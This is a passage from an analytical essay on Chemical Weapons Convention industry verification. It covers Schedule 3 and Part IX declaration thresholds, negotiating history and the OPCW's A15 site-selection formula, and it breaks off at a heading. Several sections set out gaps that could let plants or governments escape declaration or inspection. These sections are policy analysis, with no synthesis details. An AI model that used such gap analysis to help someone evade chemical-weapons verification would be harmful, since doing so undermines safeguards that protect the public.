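The difference can also decide whether inspectors may visit. Suppose five plants on one site make 90, 80, 25, 25 and 20 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride. The British total is 240 tonnes, so the site is open to routine inspection. The American total is 170 tonnes, because only the two largest plants count, so the company declares the site but it is not open to routine inspection.

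Even the American method is stricter in one respect than the rule for Schedule 2, which requires a single plant to exceed the inspection threshold. Under the American method, a site is subject to inspection if two of its plants each make 120 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride. Under the Schedule 2 rule, a site where two plants each process 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol is not subject to inspection, although their total of 12 tonnes is above the 10-tonne threshold.

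The United States also departs from the Conference's 30% limit for mixtures. BIS requires companies to count a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes up at least 80% of the mixture by weight or by volume, whichever is lower. A plant whose only output was 1,000 tonnes of a 75% mixture would have made 750 tonnes of the chemical, almost four times the inspection threshold, but would not have to file a Schedule 3 declaration. In most other countries, the same plant should be declarable and open to inspection.

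### Makers report, buyers do not

Only production counts towards the Schedule 3 thresholds, whereas processing and consumption also count for Schedule 2. A herbicide company that buys 5,000 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride a year and converts all of it therefore has no Schedule 3 site to declare. If the chemical were on Schedule 2, the company would have passed the declaration threshold 5,000 times over. (It may still have to declare the plant for its unlisted products, under separate rules.)

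Sarin and phosphorus trichloride each have one phosphorus atom per molecule and nearly the same relative molecular mass, about 140 and 137. The company's yearly purchases would thus contain enough phosphorus for about 5,100 tonnes of sarin at full yield. However, converting phosphorus trichloride into sarin takes several steps, and the intermediate chemicals are on Schedules 1 and 2, where much lower limits apply. Those limits provide a second opportunity to detect the use of a precursor for weapons, although a company making nerve agent would be unlikely to declare the intermediates either.

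National totals also leave out consumption of Schedule 3 chemicals. According to UK government guidance, they cover only production, imports and exports for these chemicals, whereas the totals for Schedule 2 chemicals include consumption. The OPCW can still roughly estimate how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a country's companies used or stored. If a country produces 10,000 tonnes, imports 5,000 and exports 2,000, its companies must have used or stored about 13,000 tonnes. But the OPCW cannot tell from these totals which companies did so.

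A government can track domestic trade in Schedule 3 chemicals itself. Britain requires companies that declare Schedule 3 production to name every British firm that supplied them with Schedule 3 chemicals or received any from them. British officials can therefore follow a chemical such as phosphorus trichloride from maker to buyer. The treaty does not require this information, so the declaration to the OPCW does not include it.

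The production-only rule makes much less difference for phosgene, because the companies that make it usually also use it. Chemical Weekly (2024) explains that companies consider the gas too dangerous to transport in bulk, so they make it on demand and consume it in the same plant at the same rate. Phosgene made this way still counts as production, even if it never reaches a storage tank, and the British form has a box for this case.

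### Volumes too large to account for

Most phosgene goes into polyurethane foams and polycarbonate plastics. *Rethinking Chlorine* (Schwan, Kleoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 German industry needed 820,000 tonnes of chlorine to make phosgene for polyurethanes and 122,000 tonnes to make it for polycarbonates. Chlorine makes up about 72% of phosgene's weight, so that is enough for roughly 1.3 million tonnes of phosgene. At that rate, German industry makes 30 tonnes in about 12 minutes and 200 tonnes in about 80 minutes.

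Inspectors could not account for such volumes the way they check an ink works. If a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and can measure its flows to within 1%, the uncertainty is 1,000 tonnes, the amount France once considered militarily significant for most countries. Even if the measurements were ten times as accurate, 100 tonnes could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

This is probably why Part VIII, unlike the rules for Schedule 2, does not require inspectors to look for diversion. Their task is to confirm that activities match the declaration and, in particular, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. A plant that declared 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes of phosgene and diverted 1,000 tonnes to a weapons programme could still have an accurate declaration.

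The cost of visiting more sites, which already worried negotiators in the 1980s, is a better reason for exempting small plants than the problem with accounting. At a plant that makes 150 tonnes a year, a 1% uncertainty is only 1.5 tonnes, so the accounts would be most useful at the sites that the 200-tonne threshold leaves out.

### Thirty tonnes on the Western Front

According to the National Academies, phosgene was the most heavily used chemical agent of the First World War and came into wide industrial use much later. The medical review *Mechanism of Phosgene-Induced Acute Lung Injury and Treatment Strategy* reports that it made up a quarter of the chemical agents produced but caused 85% of the deaths from them. Armies also used other Schedule 3 chemicals. The Trench's *Chemical Warfare in Belgium, 1915-1918* records that Belgium bought hydrogen cyanide and phosgene shells from France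 and chloropicrin shells from Britain.

The thresholds are small compared with the amount of gas used in the First World War. According to the Western Front Association, Germany used 68,000 tons, France almost 37,000 and Britain just over 25,000, or about 130,000 in total. An output of 200 tonnes would be about 0.15% of that. A government planning a long war with phosgene would need far more than a plant below the inspection threshold could make.

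Single attacks used much less. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened about 6,000 cylinders along a 7-kilometre line and released 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine, according to The Trench. On 19 December they used a mixture of phosgene and chlorine in the same area. An older version of Wikipedia's *Poison gas in World War I* gives 88 tons of gas, 1,069 casualties and 69 deaths, while the medical review reports more than 100 deaths. Gas helmets partly protected the British soldiers.

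A plant could therefore make 190 tonnes of phosgene in a year, more than twice the weight of the whole December cloud, without facing routine inspection. It could make 30 tonnes, about a third of the cloud, without declaring it. These amounts would not keep an army supplied, but they could kill many people in a city without gas masks.

### A shorter visit with more notice

Inspections of Schedule 3 sites are lighter than those of Schedule 2 sites in almost every respect.

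| | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection | Required | Not guaranteed |
| How the Secretariat selects sites | By the risk each site poses | By a weighted random draw |
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Time limit, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Standing agreement for the site | Normal | Only if the country asks for one |
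| Company records | Company must provide access as appropriate | Access only if both sides agree it would help |
| Sampling | Required by the treaty, though rare in practice | Optional |

A computer selects sites at random, giving weight to a fair geographical spread of inspections and to what the Secretariat knows about the chemical, the site and the work done there. No site may receive more than two of these inspections a year, and each country has a separate yearly cap. The UK government tells companies that it cannot estimate how often inspectors will come because so many factors affect the selection. British officials visit every newly declared Schedule 3 site above 200 tonnes to prepare it for a possible inspection.

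Inspectors usually keep to a site's normal hours, so the 24-hour limit leaves them about one working day. They concentrate on the declared plant and must negotiate access to the rest of the site. The five days' notice gives a company time to assemble its records and staff, but also to clean its equipment if it is hiding a violation.

These limits fit the narrow purpose of the visit. Looking for signs of a Schedule 1 chemical takes less time than reconciling a year's purchases and sales. But without a right to see the records, inspectors may struggle to confirm even the broad range of output the company declared.

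### Are the thresholds too high?

The wartime figures support lower thresholds, at least for the four poisons, which can be used as weapons without further chemical processing. A 1-tonne threshold for phosgene would still be ten times the one for PFIB. Negotiators considered separate thresholds for poisons and precursors in 1987, but the final treaty applies the same thresholds to both.

Defenders of the present thresholds can answer that routine inspection is only one safeguard, and that trade controls and challenge inspections cover the plants it misses. The treaty's own trade controls cover exports to countries that have not joined it. Before a company ships a Schedule 3 chemical to such a country, the government there must certify that the buyer will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate must also state the quantity, the use, and the final user's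 name and address. If the importer is a trading firm, it must name the firms it will supply.

The certificate rule has no minimum tonnage, so it covers shipments far below 30 tonnes, although it exempts packaged consumer goods and mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. But only exports to a handful of countries need a certificate, because the treaty has 193 States Parties. Governments also do not have to send the certificates to the OPCW, so its staff cannot routinely compare them.

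Trade between members depends on national export licensing and on the yearly totals, which often do not match. In those totals, a government can report trade of less than 30 tonnes with any one country as "<30". A country that imported 25 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride from each of eight others would declare 200 tonnes in all but would not have to give the exact amount from any of them.

National controls also require national laws. The OPCW (2024) counted 113 States Parties that fully required companies to report Schedule 3 production and 15 that partly did, which leaves 65 without such a rule. Many of those 65 probably have little chemical industry, but a trader trying to avoid scrutiny might prefer to ship through one of them. Trade controls also don't affect a government that makes phosgene domestically for its own use.

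A challenge inspection could cover that government's plant, whatever its output. But another country must first suspect the plant and be willing to accuse the government, and according to the UK government, no State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Other countries are also likely to know least about small undeclared plants, so they would have to rely on their intelligence services or an informer.

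The reply therefore covers only part of the gap. Still, lowering the thresholds would do little about the largest quantities. A government that wanted 100 tonnes of phosgene could more easily take 0.1% of the output of a declared 100,000-tonne plant than build a small plant to stay below 30 tonnes a year. The main physical obstacle is that such large plants consume the gas as they make it. To divert 100 tonnes, the operators would have to add pipes, tanks or filling equipment that a plastics plant does not normally need, and inspectors would be more likely to notice this equipment than a discrepancy in the accounts.

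## Plants that make no listed chemical

Most chemical plants make nothing on the three Schedules, but some could make a nerve agent. Many drugs, dyes and pesticides come from multipurpose plants, where the staff make one product for a few weeks, clean the vessels, change some pipework and start on another. Such a plant might make only an unlisted insecticide all year and still be able to switch to making a chemical weapon, yet none of the thresholds for listed chemicals would bring it to the OPCW's attention. According to UNIDIR, some delegations saw this as a gap in the draft treaty, and they also worried about undeclared plants inside sites that inspectors were already visiting.

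To close the gap, negotiators needed a way to identify plants by what they could make. They spent about seven years looking for one.

### A fourth list

Delegates proposed a fourth Schedule in 1985 and added it to the rolling text in 1987. It would have covered "super-toxic lethal" chemicals that nobody was using as weapons, for technical, financial or military reasons. It was meant to keep up with new poisons and to identify plants that could make chemical weapons. A plant that makes a very poisonous chemical already has some of the equipment and safety systems needed to make nerve agents, so it could switch to making them quickly. The Netherlands argued that without the fourth Schedule such plants might stay undeclared.

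The chemical industry in most Western countries opposed the list. The American trade association, the CMA, issued a statement in October 1987, and its European counterpart, CEFIC, wrote to the Conference on Disarmament that December. Research establishments, especially in the pharmaceutical industry, made and used small amounts of these compounds, and the proposed inspections were almost the same as those for Schedule 2. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their secrets.

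Opponents also doubted that anyone could draw up such a list. Thousands of compounds might qualify, and the toxicity of many had not been measured precisely. Some were unwanted by-products of ordinary manufacturing. Britain examined one example, PFIB, a waste gas from making non-stick plastics.

Italy argued that toxicity was a poor guide to weapons use, because a useful weapon also has to be cheap, easy to synthesise and made from raw materials available domestically. It added that any well-equipped laboratory could make 10 kilograms of such chemicals, so the list would burden a great deal of legitimate research. The point about toxicity is a good objection to treating each listed chemical as a potential weapon. It is a weaker objection to using the list to find plants, because a company that can safely contain a militarily useless poison can probably contain a useful one too.

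By 1989 only the Socialist Group still supported the fourth list, and the delegates dropped it. They moved its subject matter to a provisional part of Schedule 2, where amiton was the only chemical they could agree on. East Germany suggested keeping an open "waiting and warning list" to which any country could propose additions. Plants that handled more than a certain amount of the chemicals on that list would report them and receive occasional short checks. The closest thing to the fourth list in the final treaty is Part A of Schedule 2, which names only three chemicals, far too few to identify capable plants across a whole industry.

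### Capacity as a trigger

A plant that made none of a listed chemical, or less than the threshold, might still be able to make more than the threshold. Delegates considered requiring a declaration from every plant that had ever made chemicals for weapons, but this would have missed plants with no such history. Some therefore proposed that governments declare every plant whose production capacity exceeded a set figure, which would find plants without adding chemicals to the list.

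Experts worked on the definition in 1987, starting from an American proposal. They were mainly concerned with spare capacity, because if a plant could make far more of a key precursor than its customers could plausibly need, the surplus might be intended for weapons. UNIDIR describes a technical question that stayed open for years, but the final wording also left a more basic difficulty unresolved.

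The Conference on Disarmament's draft of August 1992 defines production capacity as the amount of "a specific chemical" that a plant could make in a year with the process it uses or plans to use. The figure is normally the nameplate capacity, which is the plant's output in test runs under the best conditions. If there is no such figure, engineers calculate one from the design. Under this definition, a multipurpose plant with a nameplate capacity of 300 tonnes of a herbicide has no capacity for sarin, because it neither uses nor plans to use a process for making sarin. The definition is useful for a Schedule 2 plant, which has to declare its capacity for the listed chemical, but it doesn't cover what else the same vessels could make.

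A plant's equipment would be better evidence of whether it could make chemical weapons. The Netherlands studied the features of potentially capable plants during a trial inspection and gave the Conference a list of those features. The final treaty uses such features for a different purpose. In the FAS copy of the Verification Annex, the "specialized equipment" of a chemical weapons factory can include high-nickel alloys and other corrosion-resistant materials, special air filters and containment enclosures. A country that converts an old weapons factory to civilian work must destroy this equipment. The country may not then use the factory for work that requires special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive chemicals, unless the Executive Council decides that the work poses no risk. A factory that has always been civilian can install the same equipment without declaring it.

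### Random checks and inspection quotas

In 1988, West Germany proposed much shorter inspections of a much wider range of plants. Each government would give the Technical Secretariat a register of the country's chemical plants above a certain capacity. The Secretariat would pick plants from the registers at random and send inspectors at short notice for an "ad hoc check" lasting a few hours.

The inspectors would take samples, analyse them on site with portable instruments, and check whether the plant was making any listed chemical it should have declared. They would investigate further only if they found one. Each country would sign a single framework agreement, so the plant would not need its own inspection agreement. The Secretariat could not order a check based on information from another government, so a visit would not imply an accusation.

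West Germany tested the idea in June 1989. It reported that inspectors could complete a check within a few hours and show with a high degree of certainty that the plant had done nothing the treaty prohibited. This was a single trial, run by the country that had proposed the method. It showed that a short visit was practical, but not how often inspectors would catch a company that was hiding something. Such a check also covers only what a plant is making at the time, so a plant that could switch to nerve agent the following week would pass.

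Other delegations raised several objections:

- The registers required a definition of "chemical industry" and rules for keeping them up to date.
- A random draw could send inspectors to perhaps thousands of plants of little relevance.
- If the Secretariat chose where to go, governments might question its independence. Brazil and Pakistan were among the countries that raised this concern.
- A plant that a government left off its register would remain out of reach.

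Britain proposed in 1989 to address these problems by letting governments choose the sites. Each country could ask the Secretariat to inspect any civilian or military facility in another country, up to a yearly quota. It might also have a quota of inspections that it had to accept. Britain took the model from the Stockholm agreement of 1986, in which European states had agreed on military confidence-building measures. The requesting country would not allege a breach or send an observer, and all parties would receive the results. Britain expected this system to need fewer visits than a random one because governments would choose the sites that worried them most.

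Critics thought this looked like challenge inspection with a quota. A British official replied that the visits would be shorter and more frequent than challenge inspections, but Britain had given few details of how they would work. The criticism had some merit, because governments would presumably use a small quota on countries they distrusted. An inspected country could take such a visit as an accusation even if it was routine under the treaty.

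The United States at first opposed any extra procedure, arguing that nobody could judge the size of the gap until negotiators had settled the rules for challenge inspections. Soon afterwards it supported both the West German and the British proposals, and the Soviet Union also came to favour the general idea. Western industry seemed to support short checks too. UNIDIR suggests this may have been because, if the organisation had a fixed budget, every ad hoc check would leave less money for Schedule 2 inspections, which worried companies more. By 1990 the delegates were leaning towards expanding the routine system instead of creating a separate one.

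### Filling the blank in the draft

The Conference on Disarmament's draft of January 1992 had an entry for this extra group of plants in its declaration rules, next to the rules for Schedule 3, but the entry contained only three dots and the words "to be agreed upon". Pierre Canonne of France had led consultations on the question in 1991, and a paper attached to the draft sets out the options that emerged.

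| Version | Plants covered | Yearly quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Broad option, January 1992 | Makers of any discrete organic chemical | More than 30 tonnes |
| Option based on composition, January 1992 | Makers of organic chemicals with certain elements or combinations of elements | More than 30 tonnes in total |
| Option based on capacity, January 1992 | Plants able to make organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Figure left blank |
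| Treaty | Makers of unlisted discrete organic chemicals, with a separate rule for those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes per site; more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical at a plant |

By June the delegates had largely agreed on the rules for all three Schedules, but not on those for plants that make no listed chemical. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) lists these plants among the few subjects on which consensus had "remained elusive". The chairman, von Wagner, therefore wrote the solution himself. He said he had aimed for overall balance and for a treaty that could adapt to future needs. The industry rules as a whole were meant to build confidence, be simple to administer, leave legitimate business alone and, like the West German and British proposals, reduce the need for challenge inspections.

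The result, Part IX of the Verification Annex, was essentially final by August 1992. It looks like a compromise between the January options. The treaty covers makers of almost any organic chemical, as in the broad option, but sets a threshold of 200 tonnes for the whole site, a figure that appears in none of the options. It keeps the 30-tonne threshold only for chemicals that contain one of three elements. Capacity is no longer part of the test. The treaty calls these plants "other chemical production facilities", usually shortened to OCPFs.

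The final text is narrower than the January draft in two other ways. Under the draft, a plant had to be declared if it was expected to exceed the threshold in the coming year. Under Part IX, only the previous year's production counts, and the declaration is due 90 days into the new year. A plant that starts up on 1 January can therefore operate for about 15 months before it must be declared to the OPCW. The draft also made finding undeclared Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals a specific aim of inspections. The treaty makes this a particular aim only for Schedule 1 chemicals, although inspectors may test any samples they take for chemicals on any of the schedules.

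### The thresholds in Part IX

Under Part IX (as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a government must list a plant site if, in the previous year, the site made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted discrete organic chemicals in total, or one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. A PSF chemical is an unlisted organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

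Only production "by synthesis" counts, so a company that extracts a natural oil from seeds has nothing to report. In the January draft, drafters considered adding "biochemical reaction" to the definition of production, but the final text mentions only chemical reactions. Whether products made by fermentation, such as antibiotics, count can therefore still be disputed.

Governments do not have to list sites that made only hydrocarbons or only explosives. An oil refinery that makes only fuels is therefore exempt, but if it also made 250 tonnes of an alcohol, its government would have to list it. Part IX gives no reason for these exclusions. Hydrocarbon plants are usually large, run continuously and make a narrow range of products, which makes them difficult to convert. The reason for excluding explosives plants is less obvious, since their staff already handle dangerous chemicals, but governments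 may have wanted to protect military secrets.

Inspectors may visit any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total. Under a separate rule, they may also visit a site if one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. On the wording of Part IX, this second rule appears redundant, because PSF chemicals are unlisted organic chemicals and any such site has already passed the general threshold.

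| Site's production in one year | Declare? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes of one fluorine-containing drug ingredient, made at one plant | Yes | No |
| The same 120 tonnes, plus 90 tonnes of aspirin | Yes | Yes |
| 25 tonnes each of five sulfur-containing drugs | No | No |
| 15 tonnes each of 20 different pesticides | Yes | Yes |
| 190 tonnes of aspirin | No | No |

The stricter rule for PSF chemicals therefore requires smaller sites to be declared, but inspectors cannot visit them routinely unless their other products take the total above 200 tonnes. The aspirin in the table makes its site subject to inspection, although aspirin contains none of the three elements. The five sulfur-containing drugs total 125 tonnes, but their site does not have to be declared because no single drug exceeds 30 tonnes. The option based on composition added different chemicals together,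 so it would have covered that site if the drugs fell within its categories.

The declarations contain little information. A government gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, and the approximate number of relevant plants. It reports the site's total production as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. It also gives a broad production range for each PSF plant. It doesn't have to name the chemicals, describe the equipment or say what the site expects to make next year.

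### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine

The January 1992 option based on capacity gives the clearest explanation for the choice of elements, linking them to the chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A company that regularly makes products with these elements is likely to have relevant raw materials, equipment and experience. For example, fluorine chemistry often requires corrosion-resistant vessels.

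The composition option also had categories for arsenic compounds and for compounds that combine nitrogen with a halogen such as chlorine. These correspond to two more groups of Schedule 1 weapons, the lewisites, which contain arsenic and chlorine, and the nitrogen mustards, which contain nitrogen and chlorine. The treaty has no special rule for plants with experience in either kind of chemistry. Its shorter list is easier for companies to apply, because they only need to check a product's formula for three elements, without looking for particular bonds or combinations.

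A formula shows only what is in the finished product. A drug company may use thionyl chloride, a sulfur compound on Schedule 3, to make a drug that contains no sulfur. Its plant is not a PSF plant, and the company has no Schedule 3 declaration to make because it consumes thionyl chloride but doesn't produce it. Delegates had also considered covering plants that use the reactions that introduce phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which would have been closer to a test of skills.

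Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine also occur in many harmless products. Methionine, an amino acid that manufacturers add to animal feed, contains sulfur, so a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year counts as a PSF plant.

### A late start and a short visit

Governments had to declare these sites from the beginning, but inspections could not start until late April 2000, the beginning of the treaty's fourth year in force, unless the Conference of the States Parties decided otherwise. During the first three years, the Secretariat had to give priority to initial inspections of Schedule 2 sites. The Director-General also had to report on the early experience with industry before the new inspections began. The delay gave a new inspectorate time to deal with the more dangerous chemicals first, and it probably made the chairman's solution easier to accept for governments that still disliked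 the idea. Part IX was the only part of the industry rules that the first review conference was specifically required to re-examine.

The visits follow nearly the same format as those to Schedule 3 sites, with five days' notice, a 24-hour limit and no automatic right for inspectors to see records. Unlike at Schedule 3 sites, the government may manage access even to the plants that are the focus of the visit, which favours the company. The same rules let the government cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection.

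The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015), a set of blank forms, shows what inspectors try to cover in that time. After a briefing and usually a tour, they describe each relevant plant, including its reactions, equipment and how it operates. They also describe the storage areas, waste treatment, laboratories, maintenance shops and medical centre. Any records they see may include production figures and lists of the chemicals on site.

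The inspectors then check their findings against the declared address, map coordinates, product groups, number of plants and production ranges. They also state whether they confirmed the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, and report any samples and remaining uncertainties.

An inspector learns far more about what a plant could make from its corrosion-resistant reactors, special ventilation and well-equipped medical centre than from its declared tonnage. But the report form has no section for assessing how easily the plant could switch to making weapons, whereas the treaty requires that assessment at the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site. Being able to make a weapon does not breach the treaty, so even a very capable plant passes if its declaration is accurate and it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

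### Tonnage as a proxy for capability

The UK government (2016) tells companies that makers of unlisted organic chemicals are relevant to the Convention because of their "versatile production capabilities". However, the thresholds are based on output, which often doesn't reflect a plant's capabilities.

Urea, a fertiliser, is a discrete organic chemical. A plant that makes 2,000 tonnes of it a day passes the 200-tonne threshold in less than two and a half hours. Such a plant runs continuously at high pressure and can make little else, so building a new nerve agent plant would be easier than converting it. The urea plant is still open to inspection every year.

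Suppose a pharmaceutical plant makes 25 tonnes a year of a potent sulfur-containing drug, in one 500-kilogram batch a week. It works in sealed vessels, filters its air and regularly changes products. If it makes little else, it has nothing to declare. If the company could produce nerve agent in batches of the same size, two batches would reach the one-tonne limit on a whole country's holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals. Industry opposed the fourth list largely because it would have covered plants of this kind, which were its intended target. Many of these plants fall below the final thresholds.

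This criticism is based on chemistry and the wording of the rules rather than a survey of plants, so it does not show how many capable plants fall below the thresholds. The thresholds do cover some capable plants. For example, a pesticide plant that makes 20 products in batches totalling 300 tonnes is open to inspection because the general rule adds its products together, whereas a rule that applied only to individual chemicals would miss it.

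A military argument also supports using tonnage. At 25 tonnes a year, the pharmaceutical plant would need 40 years to make the 1,000 tonnes that France once considered militarily significant for most countries. A government supplying an army would need larger plants or many small ones. The argument is much weaker for a terrorist group or a government attacking a town.

The best defence of tonnage as a measure is that the alternatives were worse. A list of poisons required toxicity data that did not exist. Capacity could be stated only for a particular chemical and process, and a test based on equipment would have required companies to reveal how their plants were built. Companies already record how much they make, and inspectors can check the figures without judging intentions. A low threshold for every organic chemical would have brought in more small, capable plants, but it would also have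 added many irrelevant ones to a list that inspectors could never fully inspect.

These are good reasons to use tonnage for a first selection, but they do not explain why the declarations contain so little that would help with a second. The Secretariat can use the product groups to tell a fertiliser plant from a pesticide plant, and it takes such differences into account when it chooses sites. But the declarations for two pesticide plants with the same product group and production range can look identical, even if only one plant has the sealed equipment to handle a nerve agent.

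## The formula that picks which plants are inspected

According to the OPCW, 4,441 sites that make unlisted organic chemicals were open to routine inspection at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, about one in 32, so the Technical Secretariat needs a way to choose which sites to inspect.

Part IX of the Verification Annex requires a random choice, so that companies cannot predict a visit and the Secretariat cannot single out a country. But an unweighted draw would give a urea plant the same chance of inspection as a pesticide plant, and would send most inspectors to the few countries with the most sites. The treaty therefore requires the Secretariat to weight the draw by three factors: an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, what the Secretariat knows about each site, and proposals from States Parties "on a basis to be agreed upon". The States Parties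 have never agreed on that basis, so the formula uses only geography and the characteristics of the sites. For this reason the OPCW classes it as an interim measure, although the Secretariat has used some version of it since 2008.

### From drawing countries to drawing sites

When these inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat first drew a country and then a site within it. According to *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018), a country's chance of being drawn at first depended on how many sites it had, but from 2002 to 2007 every country had the same chance. During those years, the only site in one country was 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as the average site in a country with 1,000 sites.

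Governments proposed several alternatives. In March 2004 the United States and Switzerland suggested keeping the two steps but letting governments give "nomination points" to sites they wanted inspected. In May 2005 a Dutch diplomat leading the consultations proposed that the Secretariat draw sites directly, without drawing a country first. This proposal also included nomination points. The points would have supplied the treaty's missing third factor, but they could also have looked like accusations, as could the inspection quotas that Britain proposed in 1989.

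On 22 May 2007 the diplomat leading the talks proposed another version. Three days later the Director-General announced a simpler method that used the same formulas for geography and site characteristics but left out the nominations. It took effect in January 2008, and the Secretariat has drawn sites directly since.

The new method soon drew criticism for sending inspectors to too many unimportant plants. The States Parties' review conference of April 2008 noted that directing inspections towards more relevant sites would be desirable, and the Executive Council made a similar point twice in 2010. In 2011 two ambassadors who had led further consultations recommended better targeting, provided governments did not have to add anything to their declarations. The Secretariat therefore had to identify the most relevant plants using the sparse declarations it already received.

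The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) changed the 2007 method by revising the score that measures a site's relevance and dividing the sites into pools according to that score. The resulting method has governed inspections since January 2012.

### The A15 score

The Secretariat created the original score, A14, in 2000. Its replacement, A15, multiplies five numbers:

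A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number itself, raised to the power 1.5 |
| M | The site's yearly production of these chemicals | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 above 10,000 tonnes |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 7 if it has at least one; otherwise 1 |
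| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years divided by 10 |

A15 differs from A14 only in the values of G, which the Secretariat revised to match what inspectors had seen on site. The product groups follow the United Nations trade classification. Medicines, pesticides and organo-sulfur compounds have a value of 7, most plastics 3, and alcohols, fertilisers, dyes and soaps 1.

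A pesticide maker with four plants, at least one of them a PSF plant, and an output of 5,000 tonnes a year scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176 if inspectors have never visited it. A site with a single urea plant that makes 2,000 tonnes a day scores 1 on every factor, so its total is 1. If inspectors visited the pesticide maker and the Secretariat considered it again three years later, A would be 0.3 and the score would fall to about 353.

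Tonnage is a weak measure of what a plant could make, and the score partly corrects for this. M is highest in the middle range, probably because very large outputs usually come from single-product plants like the urea plant. But M applies to the whole site. If the pesticide maker increased its output from 9,000 to 11,000 tonnes by adding products in its existing plants, its score would drop from 1,176 to 392, even though its equipment would be at least as versatile.

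The score can also rank plants in the wrong order. A pesticide plant that makes 15 tonnes each of 20 phosphorus compounds does not count as a PSF plant, because no single product exceeds 30 tonnes, so it scores only 7. A plant that makes 150,000 tonnes a year of methionine, a sulfur-containing feed additive, does count as one and scores 49, even though the pesticide plant would probably be much easier to convert to nerve agent production.

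The score also depends on how a government counts plants, and the Secretariat has no count of its own until inspectors arrive. If the pesticide maker's four plants were units in a single building, they would generally count as one under the OPCW handbook, and the site's score would be 147 instead of 1,176.

### Four pools

Before each year's draw, the Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected sites by A15 score and divides them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

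The Secretariat first sets aside a share of the year's inspections for pool D. It then takes 85% of the remaining inspections from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C. If the three pools were the same size, an average site in pool A would be 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in pool C. The small shares for pools B and C preserve some deterrence, because a company with a low-scoring site still can't rule out an inspection.

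*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015), a presentation from the OPCW's Verification Division, gives the figures for the 2015 draw. There were 4,278 sites open to inspection and 169 inspections to allocate. The Secretariat set aside 34 inspections for pool D, which left 135 for first visits. On the 85–10–5 split, about 115 of these would go to pool A, 13 to pool B and 7 to pool C.

Since the pools rank sites within each country, a site's pool does not show how it compares with sites elsewhere. The top third of a country's sites go into pool A even if they make only fertilisers and alcohols, and a country where nearly all the sites make pesticides still has to place some of them in pool C. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives median scores for the 2022 inspections of 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, but 14% of the sites in pool A scored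 less than 10.

If a country has only one uninspected site, the rounding rules put that site in pool B whatever its score, even if it is the 1,176-point pesticide maker. The Secretariat rounds the number of sites in pool A to the nearest whole number, rounds pool B up and rounds pool C down. A third of a site therefore rounds to zero for pool A and to one for pool B.

Pool D also contains some sites that have never been inspected under Part IX. Many large works make both listed and unlisted chemicals, and since a rule change in 2014, an inspection for one category counts as an earlier visit when the Secretariat draws sites for another. This reduces repeat visits to the same company, but it also makes inspectors less likely to visit the pesticide plants at a site where they have only checked phosgene production.

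### How a country's size changes the odds

Within each pool, the Secretariat calculates two sets of points for each country. The country points depend only on how many sites it has in that pool, n:

Country points = 1 + √n / 2

A country with one site in the pool gets 1.5 points, and a country with 400 sites gets 11. The formula divides each country's points equally among its sites, so the single site gets 1.5 points and each of the 400 gets 0.0275. On this component, the single site is about 55 times as likely to be selected as any one of the 400.

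The technical points are meant to represent relevance. To calculate a country's technical points, the Secretariat adds up the A15 scores of all its sites in the pool, takes half the square root of the total and adds 1. It then divides the points among those sites in proportion to their scores. A country's chance in the draw depends equally on its share of all the country points and its share of all the technical points.

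The technical points also use a square root, so they too favour small countries. The table compares two countries as if they were the only ones in the pool.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the pool | 1 | 400 |
| A15 score of each site | 9 | 100 |
| Country points | 1.5 | 11 |
| Technical points | 2.5 | 101 |
| Country's chance in one draw | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Each site's chance in one draw | 7.2% | 0.23% |

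The site in Country X scores less than a tenth as much as any site in Country Y, but it is 31 times as likely to be selected for inspection. On technical points alone, it would still be ten times as likely. If every site in Country Y were a pesticide plant with 1,176 points, the site in Country X would still be almost three times as likely to be selected on technical points alone.

Of two sites in the same country and pool, the one with the higher score is always more likely to be picked for inspection. However, half the weight in the draw does not depend on the score, so a site with ten times the score of another is less than ten times as likely to be picked.

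Before the draw, the Secretariat checks the declarations, simulates the selection several times and corrects any errors in the data. It then freezes the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. A site whose government declares it late may miss the draw. Mistakes in declarations can also waste inspections. In 2024 inspectors visited three sites that turned out not to be subject to inspection.

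### The yearly cap on each country

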